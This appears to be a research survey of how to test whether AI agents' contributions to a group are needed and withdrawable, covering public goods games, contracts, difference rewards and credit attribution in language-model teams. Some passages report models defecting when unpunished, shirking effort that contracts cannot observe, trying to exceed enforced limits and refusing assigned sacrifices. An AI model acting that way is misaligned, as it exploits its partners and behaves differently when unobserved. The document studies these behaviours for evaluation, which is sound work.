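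Milder responses deter less. If the others stop contributing for one round and then resume, the later loss is $12\delta$, which is smaller than the gain whenever $\delta$ is below 1. Stopping for two rounds deters withdrawal if $\delta$ is at least about 0.62, and stopping for three rounds does so if it is at least about 0.54. If the others would contribute whatever happened, an agent would gain by withdrawing at any $\delta$. Whether a contribution is withdrawable now depends on how these particular partners behave as well as on the rules of the game.

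### Running the withdrawal twice

A tester can calculate two counterfactuals from the same recorded game. Both set the agent's contribution in one round to zero. In the *fixed* version, the other agents act exactly as recorded, and only the payoffs change. In the *responding* version, the other agents see the altered history and choose again from that point on.

With a weight of 0.8, the four players play five rounds on average, and full contribution is worth 160 tokens to each. The table shows what happens if one of them withdraws in the first round.

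| | Own effect | Effect on the other three together |
|---|---|---|
| Others' actions fixed | +12 | −24 |
| Others respond by stopping for good | −36 | −168 |

In the responding version, the player who withdraws gets 44 and then an expected 80 from the later rounds, or 124 in total. Each of the others gets 24 and then 80. Together the others lose 168 tokens, of which only 24 come from the missing contribution. The other 144 come from the breakdown that followed, in which they took part. A report should give both the 168 and the 24, because the larger figure alone would credit one player's 20 tokens with everything the group later produced, while the smaller alone would leave out the player's reason to keep contributing.

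When the partners are language models, their choices vary from run to run, so the tester also has to rerun the unaltered game from the same point several times. Otherwise, ordinary variation would look like a response to the withdrawal. The result also depends on what the withdrawing agent does afterwards, so the tester must state this. In the table it stops contributing, but some partners might forgive an agent that resumed.

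If withdrawing leaves the agent better off in the fixed version but worse off in the responding one, long-run self-interest is enough to explain why it contributes. To find out whether the agent would contribute even if that left it worse off overall, the tester has to remove the later penalty. One way is to announce which round is the last, since partners can't retaliate after it. In theory, this affects earlier rounds too, because if nobody will contribute in the last round, an agent has nothing to lose by withdrawing in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The other way is to let the agent make a choice that its partners can't observe, although this works only if the agent believes that nobody will find out.

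A drop to zero in an agent's last-round contribution needs a separate check, because the agent may end up worse off as a result, as Qwen3-235B did in the collective-risk game.

### Fines and the cost of imposing them

A penalty can also apply within the round. A player who withdraws and must pay a fine $F$ ends with $44 - F$, which is less than the 32 from contributing if $F$ is above 12. With such a fine, the contribution still costs 20 tokens and is still worth 24 to the others, but it is no longer withdrawable, even if the players never meet again.

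The calculation is this simple only when someone outside the game imposes the fine. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, members of the sanctioning institution had to punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. Under this rule, four players would need to spend 5 tokens between them to make withdrawal unprofitable. If all seven agents joined the institution, withdrawing 20 tokens would save an agent about 15.4, so the other six would need to spend one token each. Each would prefer that the others spend the tokens. Punishing is therefore also a contribution, which the others may need and the punisher could profitably withdraw.

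Members could also spend a token to give another member one token as a reward. All the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewarded more than they punished, whereas humans in the experiment that the game was based on punished 1.66 times for every reward. But the most cooperative model, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for the humans, and groups of its copies sustained contributions over 15 rounds with hardly any punishment. Agents' labels changed every round, so members could sanction an agent immediately but could not single it out later.

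The paper is best known for finding that models trained to reason at length cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average, and o1-preview gave 9.2. The results cover models that the researchers ran between January and March 2025, and even among these the pattern was uneven. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens as the researchers raised its reasoning setting, although the figure for the highest setting comes from a single run. 72 per cent of the time, o1-mini chose the institution without sanctions, where members did not risk punishment for keeping their tokens.

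### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, using four games. The prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game have the structure already described, in which withholding always earns a player more in a single round. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both end up at the lowest price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

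The researchers paired and grouped six models in every combination, with three repeats of each, and told every model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When they played each game only once, with nothing added, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including the two that did not use reasoning. This seems to conflict with the results of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but they gave their models no goal, so the instructions may explain the difference.

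Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism. Under *repetition*, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under *reputation*, players met new partners each time and saw a record of how those partners had behaved. One version of the record also covered the partners' earlier partners.

A *mediator* is a third party that players can allow to choose for them. In the four-player linear game, a mediator could contribute everyone's tokens if all four players delegate to it, and contribute nothing otherwise. A player who stayed out and kept its own tokens would then earn 20, instead of the 44 it would earn if the others still contributed. The mediator would withhold the others' tokens in the same round, whereas under repetition the threat of withdrawal took several rounds to work.

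A *contract* moves payments between players according to what they do. Suppose everyone who contributes collects $t$ tokens from each of the other three players. If all four contribute, the payments cancel out. A player who withdraws pays $3t$ and collects nothing, so withdrawing leaves that player worse off once $t$ is above 4. At $t = 8$, the player who withdraws pays 24 tokens, which is what the other three lose from the withdrawal. Those three therefore no longer need the contribution, although the group as a whole would still lose 12 tokens.

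In *CoopEval*, the models proposed the mediators and contracts, voted on them and then played under the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models start out equally common and those that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

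| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | Public goods game after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.17 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.10 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller kind of reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among selfish players, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that rely on them. The proof uses threats like the grim trigger. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The incentives were sufficient for cooperation in each case, so the large differences in the table reflect how the models played.

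Contracts did well in the public goods game partly because the models wrote them well. In 94 per cent of cases, the proposed contract would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. Repetition suffered because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often withheld in the first round, before any partner had given them a reason to. Reputation failed because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so an agent gained little from a good record.

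Changing the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to how the models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this doesn't show that they ignored the future. The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, so the grim trigger condition again gives a threshold of 0.5. A selfish player who calculated correctly would therefore cooperate throughout the tested range. Probabilities below 0.5 would better test whether the models consider future rounds.

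### Removing the punishment

Experiments on a model still in training show what enforcement can hide. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents, each made up of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. The reward depended only on the team's result. At intervals over 200 training steps, the researchers tested the model in cooperation games that were not part of its training.

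In a public goods game with no punishment, the average contribution was 81 per cent of the endowment at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at step 200. When agents could punish each other, the average stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. A tester who ran only the version with punishment would have concluded that the model's cooperation had not changed.

In the last round without punishment, nobody contributed in 71 per cent of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. Agents that contribute only while it can still influence others would be expected to behave this way. But the later versions of the model also started by giving generously and gave less as the game went on, so contributions in some runs may have declined to zero by the end for that reason. Running the same game without a known end would help to separate the two explanations.

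The researchers also used a self-sacrifice game in which later punishment is impossible. A simulated crew of eight shares an air supply that will last until rescue only if two members leave, and leaving means death. The crew can draw lots, but nobody has to obey the result. An agent that cares only about its own survival should never leave, since staying can't make its chances worse. The first two departures are needed and withdrawable, and any further ones are redundant.

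In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. Redundant deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.30 or less from step 150 onwards. At step 200, the crew ran out of air in 2 of 30 runs. Most of the agents chosen by lot had refused to leave, and nobody replaced them. One had offered to leave if the group wanted it to, but stayed, finally reasoning that leaving meant certain death while rescue might still come early.

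The two counterfactuals differ here in the opposite direction from those in the repeated public goods game. If an agent refuses to leave and everyone else's choices stay fixed, the whole crew dies. If the others can respond, one of them may go instead, and the refusal does the group no net harm. In the earlier runs, the crew could survive refusals this way. Between 61 and 77 per cent of agents chosen by lot obeyed at the checkpoints for which Zarov and colleagues give a figure, yet no crew died.

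Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the model's cooperation more conditional without making the model simply selfish. Some of their evidence comes from a stag hunt, a game in which a risky joint hunt pays more than a safe alternative if enough players join. The share of agents choosing the hunt fell from 98 to 56 per cent, and more agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning. Explicitly selfish language did not become more common. However, an agent's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, and comparing versions from one training run can't establish that the shared reward caused the change.

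### Are good incentives enough?

An agent that contributes only because withdrawing would leave it worse off still helps everyone else, and this may be the best kind of contribution for an operator who needs the shared resource. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" and argue that methods such as prompting a model to be kind depend on the goodwill of whoever deploys it. Their selection results support this. The more cooperative models earned less and died out of the simulated population when there was no mechanism, but selection favoured models that cooperated when there was repetition, mediators or contracts.

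Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, defend the opposite view. They draw on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can specify what to do in every situation. For instance, two firms' agents might agree to build software together under a contract that penalises an agent for delivering nothing but can't measure its effort.

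In Huang and colleagues' formal version, the world can be in various states, and a mechanism can distinguish only some of them. It must apply the same rules in states it can't distinguish, even if the best joint action differs between them. They assume that, under every available mechanism, the world has a positive probability of being in a state where no joint action that maximises the group's total payoff is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. Selfish agents therefore fall short of the best total on average, even if they always reach the best available equilibrium.

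The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption, because the conclusion follows from it in a few lines. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider such cases unrealistic. The assumption still has to be checked for each setting. In a simple token game where the rules record every contribution, for example, a large enough fine removes the problem.

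Their remedy is an agent that maximises its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the group's total. In the four-player linear game, withdrawing 20 tokens gains the agent 12 and lowers the total by 12, so such an agent contributes willingly if $\lambda$ is at least 1. This agent needs no contract, but it must be able to recognise the situations that the contract can't distinguish. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the best joint action becomes an equilibrium, though worse equilibria may also exist.

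Huang and colleagues tested this with five models in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that added a hidden choice between high and low effort. Contracts could depend only on whether an agent cooperated or defected. The table shows how close the agents came to the best total payoff, with a maximum score of 100.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
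|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the enforced contract, the agents with the selfish instruction chose to cooperate about 82 per cent of the time but often put in less effort where nobody could check. In the version without hidden effort, the remaining shortfall was 16 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the theory well. The bottom row is weaker evidence because the experimenters had told those agents to maximise the quantity the table measures. It shows that the models could find the best outcome when asked, but not whether they would seek it without that instruction.

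The middle row doesn't fit either view well. When the models had no instruction about whose payoff to maximise, an agreement they knew nobody would enforce raised the score from 9 to 89, as much as an enforced contract did. Fear of a penalty can't explain this. The models may have been keeping their word, or negotiating may have clarified the task for them.

Enforcement can also hide what an agent tried to do from a tester who records only outcomes. In Huang and colleagues' fishing game, the enforced contract automatically cut each catch to the agreed limit, but selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28 per cent of rounds. Some contracts there also failed for a reason unrelated to the theorem, because the models set limits well below what the fish stock could sustain. They did this even when the stock regrew at a known, fixed rate, which made a complete contract possible.

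Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on willingness also has a weakness, because a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group and cause its collapse. They also estimated $\lambda$ from how the models played without a contract or an instruction about whose payoff to maximise. It was close to zero for four of the five models and about 4 for GPT-4o. If these estimates carried over to the four-player linear game, only GPT-4o would contribute unprompted. But GPT-4o's choices were the most random of the five. Tewolde and colleagues observed that it identified one action as always better for itself and then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable, so some of its apparent concern for others may be noise.

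## Choosing what replaces the withdrawn contribution

In a token game, the payoff formula shows what everyone would have earned if one agent had given nothing. A team of language models writing software has no such formula, so a tester has to rerun the task or estimate how the program would have turned out without the model that checks the code. Either way, the tester must choose a *reference action*, which replaces the withdrawn contribution.

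The choice of replacement can change the answer even when the tester knows the rules. A *null action* leaves an agent in place doing nothing, whereas *deletion* also removes its share of the result, its tools and its messages. In the four-player linear game, a player who stays in but gives nothing reduces what each of the others earns from 32 tokens to 24. If the tester deletes that player and keeps the multiplier at 1.6, the other three put in 60 tokens, the pool pays out 96, and each of them still earns 32. They needed the player's contribution but not the player, because the contribution added 32 tokens to the pool and the player took 32 out.

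### One decision and five references

Engineers met this problem when they trained groups of agents to pursue a common goal. If every agent's reward is the group's score, that reward also rises and falls with what all the others do, so an agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give each agent a *difference reward* instead. If $G(z)$ is the group's score when the agents take the actions $z$, $z_{-i}$ stands for everyone's actions except agent $i$'s, and $c_i$ is a fixed reference action, the reward is

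$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

A positive value means that the agent's action did more for the group than the reference would have. Wolpert and Tumer set the reference to zero, as if the agent "had never existed", and call the result the wonderful life utility after Frank Capra's film. They describe the operation as "fictional" because it ignores how the rest of the system would have reacted.

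One of their examples has two routers, X and Y, with one packet each to send. A shared link costs 1 in total if one packet uses it and 8 if both do. Each router also has a private link that costs 2. Suppose Y uses the shared link. The group's cost is 3 if X uses its private link and 8 if X uses the shared one. The table compares each of X's choices with five possible references. A positive number means X's choice saved the group money compared with the reference.

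| What replaces X's choice | Group's cost with the replacement | Saving if X used the private link | Saving if X used the shared link |
|---|---|---|---|
| X sends nothing | 1 | −2 | −7 |
| X always uses the private link | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Another router, which uses the shared link 20% of the time | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| A coin toss between the links | 5.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| X's own average, if it uses the shared link 80% of the time | 7 | +4 | −1 |

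Using the private link looks harmful compared with sending nothing and helpful compared with a coin toss. Sending nothing leaves the packet undelivered, which this cost doesn't count, so any delivery looks like a loss by comparison. But the private link scores 5 more than the shared link in every row, so X would learn to prefer it whichever reference its designers had chosen.

Wolpert and Tumer prove the general version. The second term of the difference reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. They note that the reference can affect how well the agents perform, but that within wide ranges it doesn't affect whether they do better than agents that receive the group's score. The choice matters more to a tester who wants to know whether X helped or harmed the group, because the sign of the score depends on the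 reference.

### Comparing an agent with its own average

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compared a fixed reference with the agent's average action. They had 100 agents each decide whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. Agents learned best when they were rewarded based on a comparison of their action with the average, and they struggled to learn from the group's score alone. As the collection grew to as many as 1,000 devices, only the average-action version made effective use of the extra ones.

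Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed a related method called COMA. They point out that difference rewards usually require extra simulations and that a suitable default action can be hard to choose. COMA avoids both problems by training a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the group's future reward from the current state and everyone's actions. It then scores an agent's action as

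$$A_i(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi_i(u' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},u')\big).$$

$s$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of actions that the agents took, and $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$'s action. $Q$ is the critic's estimate, and $\pi_i(u' \mid \tau_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would choose action $u'$ given its history $\tau_i$. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the reward the group could expect if agent $i$ acted as it usually does in that situation and the others acted as they did. The others' actions are fixed only at that moment. The estimate also covers later rewards, so it includes teammates' later responses as far as the critic has learned to predict them.

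COMA trained agents to fight simulated battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit, and performed better on average than the other methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tried. But it is a poor way to find out whether a team needs a particular agent, because it compares the agent with itself. The agent's scores therefore average out to zero over the actions it usually takes, however useful it is.

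If the test compares each contribution with what the player usually does, a player who gives 20 tokens in every round of the four-player linear game would always score zero and look irrelevant. One who gives 20 in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest would score +6 for giving and −6 for withholding, since the group's total is 128 tokens with the contribution and 116 without it, an average of 122. To find out whether the others need a player's tokens, a tester has to compare the contribution with something outside the player's habits, such as giving nothing.

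### Removing an agent or redrawing its answer

The same difference matters in teams of language models. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several models each propose an answer and a program called a router picks one to use. In the paper's simplest example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's 20 per cent. The team earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

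If both answers are right, the team is certain to earn 1. If agent 1 is removed, the router still has agent 2's right answer, so the team still earns 1. The team didn't need agent 1 on this question, even though agent 1 would get most of the credit if credit were based on a log of whose answers the router used.

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish this *removal* from *retention*, in which the agent stays in the team but the tester samples a new answer from it. The table uses their example with the added assumptions that agent 1 gets this question right 60 per cent of the time and that the router's odds stay the same when agent 1 gives a new answer. A positive score means the original answer helped.

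| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team's expected reward | Reward without agent 1 | Score by removal | Score by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.32 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

When both are right, redrawing gives agent 1 a positive score because its new answer might have been wrong and the router would probably have used it. Redrawing measures whether this answer was better than agent 1's usual one, and the scores again average out to zero over the agent's own answers. Removal is the better way to find out whether the team needs an agent, because it measures whether having that agent available helped, but the team must still be able to run without it. A chain in which one model plans, another solves and a third criticises may stop working if the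 tester deletes the solver, but the tester can always redraw the solver's output.

A record of the team's successes can't replace either comparison. Suppose two agents are each right half the time, and the router either always uses agent 1 or always uses agent 2. Both teams succeed half the time, although agent 1 decides everything in one of them and nothing in the other. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this can happen in any system with at least two agents, so the tester also needs to know what each agent proposed.

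Even then, the logs may be incomplete, because they usually show the reward only for the answer the router used. Ben-Gal and Tong fill the gap by giving extra weight to the rewards of agents the router seldom picks. They tested this on school maths problems with three agents built on a small Llama model. Early in training, updates based on the estimated removal scores were 1.9 times as noisy as updates based on the team's reward. Later, when the router had become confident and rarely picked some agents, they were 15.4 times as noisy. When the researchers also graded the unused answers and calculated the scores exactly, the updates were less noisy than those based on the team's reward, so it is better to grade every answer where possible.

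### Replacing an agent with a random one

A random policy is a simple reference when an agent can't easily be absent, as in a game that needs a fixed number of players. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, replaced one agent at a time with one that picks every action at random, and calculated

$$\phi_i = Y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_i^{(k)},$$

where $Y$ is the group's actual result and $Y_i^{(k)}$ is its result in the $k$th run with a random agent in place of agent $i$. Weinberg used five such runs per agent.

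In one game, two agents crossed a small grid and earned a bonus if both reached their goals at the same time. Their average score was 7.69. Replacing one agent with one that moved at random lowered the score to 2.82, and replacing the other lowered it to 2.36, so by this measure the group needed both. In another game, two predators chased prey and scored 0 on average. Replacing one of them with a random agent raised the score to 8.33, so that predator's contribution was negative, meaning its strategy was worse for the group than moving at random.

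The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The test covered only 25 episodes of the grid game and 20 of the chase. The agents followed simple strategies that Weinberg acknowledges were far from the best, and a statistical model fitted to recorded play predicted how the others would respond to the replacement. For the grid game, the drops above are 4.87 and 5.33, but another passage in the paper gives 4.20 and 5.80 for replacing one agent at a time.

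A negative score against a random reference also doesn't mean that the group would do better without the agent, because a predator that moves at random still occupies space and may block the prey's escape. Where random actions do damage, a positive score can overstate the agent's contribution. A driverless car that never left its parking space would seem to contribute a lot to traffic safety when compared with one that steered at random.

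### Deleting an agent or changing its model

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared several kinds of replacement in the same teams of language models. They used four sets of tasks: crafting objects in a text version of Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work such as scheduling and email (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers with different roles. The workers either worked independently, shared their findings, took instructions from an orchestrator that divided up the task, or both shared findings and took instructions.

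All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers either deleted an agent or kept its role, instructions and tools but ran it on another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how this changed the share of tasks the team completed, using 100 tasks from each set and three runs. Each figure below is one agent's average effect across cases in which the researchers had also deleted or replaced different sets of its teammates.

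Deletion lowered the success rate in 91 per cent of cases and never raised it by more than 1.7 percentage points. Replacement raised the success rate in 46 per cent of cases, and its typical effect was 1.2 points, about half that of deletion (2.6). The difference was clearest for the orchestrators. Deleting one lowered the team's success rate by 16 to 34 points, but the teams hardly needed GPT-5.4 in that role, since the effect of replacing it with another model ranged from a 4-point fall to a 3-point rise.

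Deletion partly measures how the designers distributed the tools. In the programming teams, only the Coder agent could edit the solution. Deleting it lowered success by 62 points when the agents worked independently and by 64 when they shared findings without an orchestrator. Any agent with the only editing tool would look indispensable, however little effort it made. The Coder's model mattered too, because replacing it lowered success in all four team structures. Lu and colleagues also criticise the common practice of giving a team a score of zero if it can't run after a deletion, since this can confuse an agent's work on the task with its role in keeping the system running.

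Replacement also has a weakness, because the result depends on the substitute. When Lu and colleagues tried other models, larger substitutes did not consistently do better. A finding that a team doesn't need an agent's model therefore applies only to the substitute used, which the tester should name.

Whether a contribution seems needed also depends on which result the tester measures. Lu and colleagues switched the members of MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents, one at a time from GPT-5-mini to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Switching the agent that reviews safety lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the score on medical ethics questions by 8. Switching the specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points. The effects on ethics are the stronger evidence, because there were only 100 diagnostic questions and a change of 1 point is a single answer. Switching three of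 the agents together raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy, whereas deleting three agents lowered it by 4.6.

### Asking a model to imagine the agent absent

Rerunning a team without each member in turn is expensive. A cheaper method is to show a language model what the team did and ask whether the team would have succeeded without a particular agent. Lu and colleagues tested this method by comparing four models' judgements with the results of deleting every possible combination of agents. On the document research tasks, running all the combinations cost about $1,417 per team structure, while asking the models cost about $5.

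The table shows how well the judges ranked the reduced teams, given as a range across the four models. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge put the teams in the right order, 0 means the judge's order was unrelated to the right one, and a negative value means it was closer to the reverse.

| Tasks | Independent | Sharing findings | Orchestrator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.18 to 0.47 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
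| WorkBench | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −0.77 to −0.72 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.92 | −0.27 to 0.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.83 |

A team's success varies from run to run, so perfect agreement was not possible. When Lu and colleagues repeated the actual deletions on PlanCraft, the repeats correlated with one another at only 0.76 to 0.86. By that standard, the judges did quite well at ranking the PlanCraft teams that had only an orchestrator. They failed almost completely on teams that combined an orchestrator with shared findings, and they tended to reverse the order on independent teams doing document research.

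The judges were much worse at estimating how often a reduced team would succeed. In 50 of the 64 combinations of judge, task set and team structure, their estimates were less accurate than guessing the true average every time. They usually overestimated success. On PlanCraft, they were wrong about 30 to 52 per cent of individual cases, mostly by predicting success for teams that failed. They did best on independent programming teams, where it was easy to see that nobody could solve the problem without the Coder.

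The judges overestimated the typical effect of removing an agent, putting it at 4.8 points against 2.6 in the actual deletions, and particularly exaggerated the importance of orchestrators. GPT-5.4 was no better a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini to follow a checklist, revise its judgement or take a majority vote of three improved its ranking of the PlanCraft teams with both kinds of communication to about 0.64, but made its estimates of their success rates even less accurate. A tester could use imagined removal to decide which agents to delete first, but would still have to run the deletions before claiming that a team needs one of them.

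### Free riding under a shared reward

All these methods measure an agent's effect on the group's result. Foerster and colleagues designed COMA for teams in which every agent receives the same reward, and most uses of difference rewards also start from a single score for the group. In such a team, if withdrawing a contribution lowers the group's reward, it also lowers the agent's own, so no contribution can be both needed and withdrawable.

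A test for free riding has to include a cost that falls on the agent alone. Suppose each of $n$ agents receives the team's reward in full, withdrawing a contribution would lower that reward by $D$, and the agent would save a private cost $c$, such as effort. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = c - D, \qquad \Delta_{\text{others}} = -(n-1)D .$$

Without a private cost, the agent always loses when the others do. With a private cost $c$, a contribution is both needed and withdrawable whenever $D$ is above zero and no greater than $c$. In a team of five, for example, an agent's work might raise the shared reward by 0.03 and cost the agent 0.05. The agent would gain 0.02 by withholding it, and the other four would lose a total of 0.12. A tester who measured only the shared reward would record a drop of 0.03 and couldn't tell whether the agent was free riding, had made a mistake or couldn't do the work.

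Dividing the reward also separates an agent's interests from the group's. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the router uses. When both answers in their example are right, agent 1's expected reward is 0.8 and agent 2's is 0.2. Without agent 1, agent 2 would receive the full 1. Agent 1's answer therefore takes 0.8 from agent 2 and adds nothing to the team's total. If both agents received the team's reward, agent 1's withdrawal would change neither agent's reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that training under the divided reward pushes an agent to increase its own expected reward, even when this only takes reward away from its competitors. Foerster and colleagues give a related reason for using shared rewards, which is that individual ones often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the group.

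Of the possible private costs, computing is the easiest to record in language-model teams, where developers count it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Lu and colleagues tracked token use alongside success. In the office tasks, deleting the agent whose removal looked most beneficial raised the team's success rate by 3.5 points and cut its token use by 26.5 per cent. This doesn't show that the agent was free riding or sacrificing anything, because the operator paid for the tokens and the agent's own payoff didn't depend on them. Tokens become a private cost only if the agent has a reason to save them, such as a limited budget that it also needs for its own task, or a penalty for long outputs in its training reward.

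## Measuring contributors who can stand in for one another

Removing one agent at a time can make every member of a successful team look useless. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, all contribute to a project that needs at least three contributors to succeed. Success is worth 10 tokens to each agent, and contributing costs 4.

| Agents that withdraw | Project | Each agent that withdrew ends with | Each agent that contributed ends with |
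|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | – | 6 |
| Any one | Succeeds | 10 | 6 |
| Any two | Fails | 0 | −4 |

The *leave-one-out effect* is the change in the group's result when a tester removes one agent and keeps the rest. Here it is zero for all four agents. Each contribution on its own is withdrawable and not needed, since the agent would gain 4 tokens by holding back and the others would lose nothing. But any two contributions are needed as a pair, because if both were withdrawn, the other two agents would each lose 10 tokens and the two that withdrew would each lose 6. The four leave-one-out effects add up to zero, so their sum does not show this loss.

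### Three scores for the same agent

Several measures avoid the zero by using the results of smaller groups as well as the full one. Here $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ achieves, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $n$ is the number of agents in the full group $N$.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the group assembling one agent at a time. An agent's score is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the four-agent case, the project starts to succeed when the third agent arrives. There are 24 orders, and each agent comes third in 6 of them, so each scores 1/4. The general formula gives the same number:

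$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 only when $S$ contains exactly two of the other three agents. There are three such groups, each with a weight of $2!\,1!/4! = 1/12$.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has four properties: the scores add up to the full group's result, interchangeable agents get the same score, an agent that never changes the result gets zero, and scores for separate results can be added together.

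The *Banzhaf index* takes its name from John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. It counts every group of the other agents equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The other three agents can form eight groups, including the empty one, and agent A decides the outcome in the three groups that have two members, so its score is 3/8. This is the probability that A would be pivotal if each of the others tossed a coin to decide whether to contribute. The four scores add up to 1.5, so they aren't shares, although some users rescale them to add up to 1, which would give each agent 1/4.

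Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how close an agent actually came to being decisive. It is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would leave the result intact but make it depend on the agent. If B had withdrawn, the project would still have succeeded but would have depended on A, so $k$ is 1 and A's score is 1/2. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could decide the result, so each winning voter's score is 1/6.

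The three scores rank the four agents equally because the agents are interchangeable, but the scores can disagree when agents aren't. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a medical team can reach the right diagnosis in two ways. Agent A picks out the signs and symptoms from a patient's record and agent B infers a heart attack from them, or agent C infers it directly from the record. The table compares this case with three versions of the group project.

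| Case | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contribute and three are enough: each of the four | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| The same, with a fifth agent that does nothing: the idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the four has left: each of the remaining three | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two ways to a diagnosis: agent C | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
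| Two ways to a diagnosis: agent A or agent B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

C gets four times as much Shapley credit as A because C can produce the diagnosis alone, while A needs B. But all three have the same degree of responsibility, because removing one other contributor is enough to make any of them decisive.

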